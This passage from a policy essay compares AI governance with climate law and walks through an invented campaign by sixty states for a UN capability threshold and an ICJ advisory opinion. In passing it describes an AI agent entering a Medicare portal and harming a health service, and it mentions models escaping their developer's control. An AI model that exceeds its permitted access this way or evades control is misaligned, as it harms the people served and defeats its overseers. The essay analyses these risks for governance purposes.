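Harm caused by an AI agent is easier to trace to its source than harm caused by climate change. Vanuatu would struggle to prove that a particular country's emissions caused a particular flood. OpenAI's records showed which agent had entered the Medicare portal, on what day, and roughly what it did there. But the company held this evidence, so a duty to report quickly may help a microstate more than a heavy penalty it could not enforce.

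The time a developer takes to warn the victim after discovering an incident is also easy to measure. OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare case. A common deadline for such warnings would be about as simple a demand as the 1.5°C limit, though states would learn only about harm that had already happened.

### A hypothetical campaign by sixty states

Suppose, in an invented example, that sixty states without large amounts of compute start a campaign at the UN in early 2027. They want governments to ban the release of any model above a certain capability threshold until independent evaluators approve it. They also want the International Court of Justice to say what a government owes other countries when companies on its territory develop dangerous AI.

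The sixty states would first have to define the threshold. Suppose they chose the ability to break into well-defended test networks without human help. The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to recommend a limit, but it could compare the risks at several levels of that ability, as the IPCC compared 1.5°C with 2°C. This would give the states an official basis for their demand. However, the panel cannot force developers to let it test their strongest models, so the work could stall if they refused.

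At the New York talks in May 2027, the sixty could next ask for the common understandings to include the threshold. If the co-chairs wanted a text that every government could accept, the United States or China could have it removed, as the Arab states and Russia did with references to fossil fuels in Antalya. The campaign might get agreement on common risk categories, which would help in later talks but would not restrict any model.

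The General Assembly could then vote on the threshold. The campaign's sixty states are less than a third of the Assembly's 193 members. When the Assembly endorsed the Court's climate opinion in May 2026, 149 countries voted for or against. At that turnout, a resolution would need 75 votes for a simple majority, so the campaign would have to win over another 15 states. If the Assembly treated the subject as an "important question", which requires two thirds, the resolution would need 100 votes and the campaign would have to win over another 40.

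A majority for a resolution limiting frontier models looks achievable, since 163 states voted in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. But such a limit would affect powerful companies directly, and the American threats over shipping show how a majority can shrink. Even if the resolution passed, it would only be a recommendation, so a developer could lawfully ignore its threshold, though campaigners could use it to criticise the developer.

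A request for an advisory opinion would be easier to pass, because it would not ask any government to restrict its companies yet. To keep the majority together, the drafters would probably leave out the threshold and ask generally about the duty to prevent harm. Once the Assembly had voted, no country could veto the case, though any could argue before the judges that the law imposes no such duty.

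In an opinion on frontier AI, the International Court of Justice would have fewer sources to draw on than it had for its 2025 climate opinion, which used the climate treaties, COP decisions and a long record of agreed science. There is no universal treaty on frontier AI. The Court could start from the customary duty of states to prevent significant harm to the environment beyond their borders, but it would have to decide whether a similar duty covers a hacked health service or a model that escapes its developer's control.

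An older case suggests that the International Court of Justice might be cautious. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The judges answered in 1996 that it would generally violate the laws of war, but they could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. They also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but thirty years later the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

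An opinion on AI might similarly find that governments must supervise developers with reasonable care, without naming a level of capability. The Court interprets existing law, so it would have no basis for choosing a level that governments had not agreed on. Like the climate opinion, an AI opinion would not be binding, but a government drafting a law like Australia's could cite it if accused of overreaching.

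The Court delivered its climate opinion 28 months after the Assembly asked for it. If an opinion on AI took as long, the Court would answer a December 2027 request in April 2030. At the pace the scientific panel cites, AI systems would by then complete tasks 16 to 128 times as long as they could when the Assembly voted. The sixty states would do better to ask about duties that apply to any model, such as testing it and warning its victims, than about a threshold that developers might cross before the judges replied.
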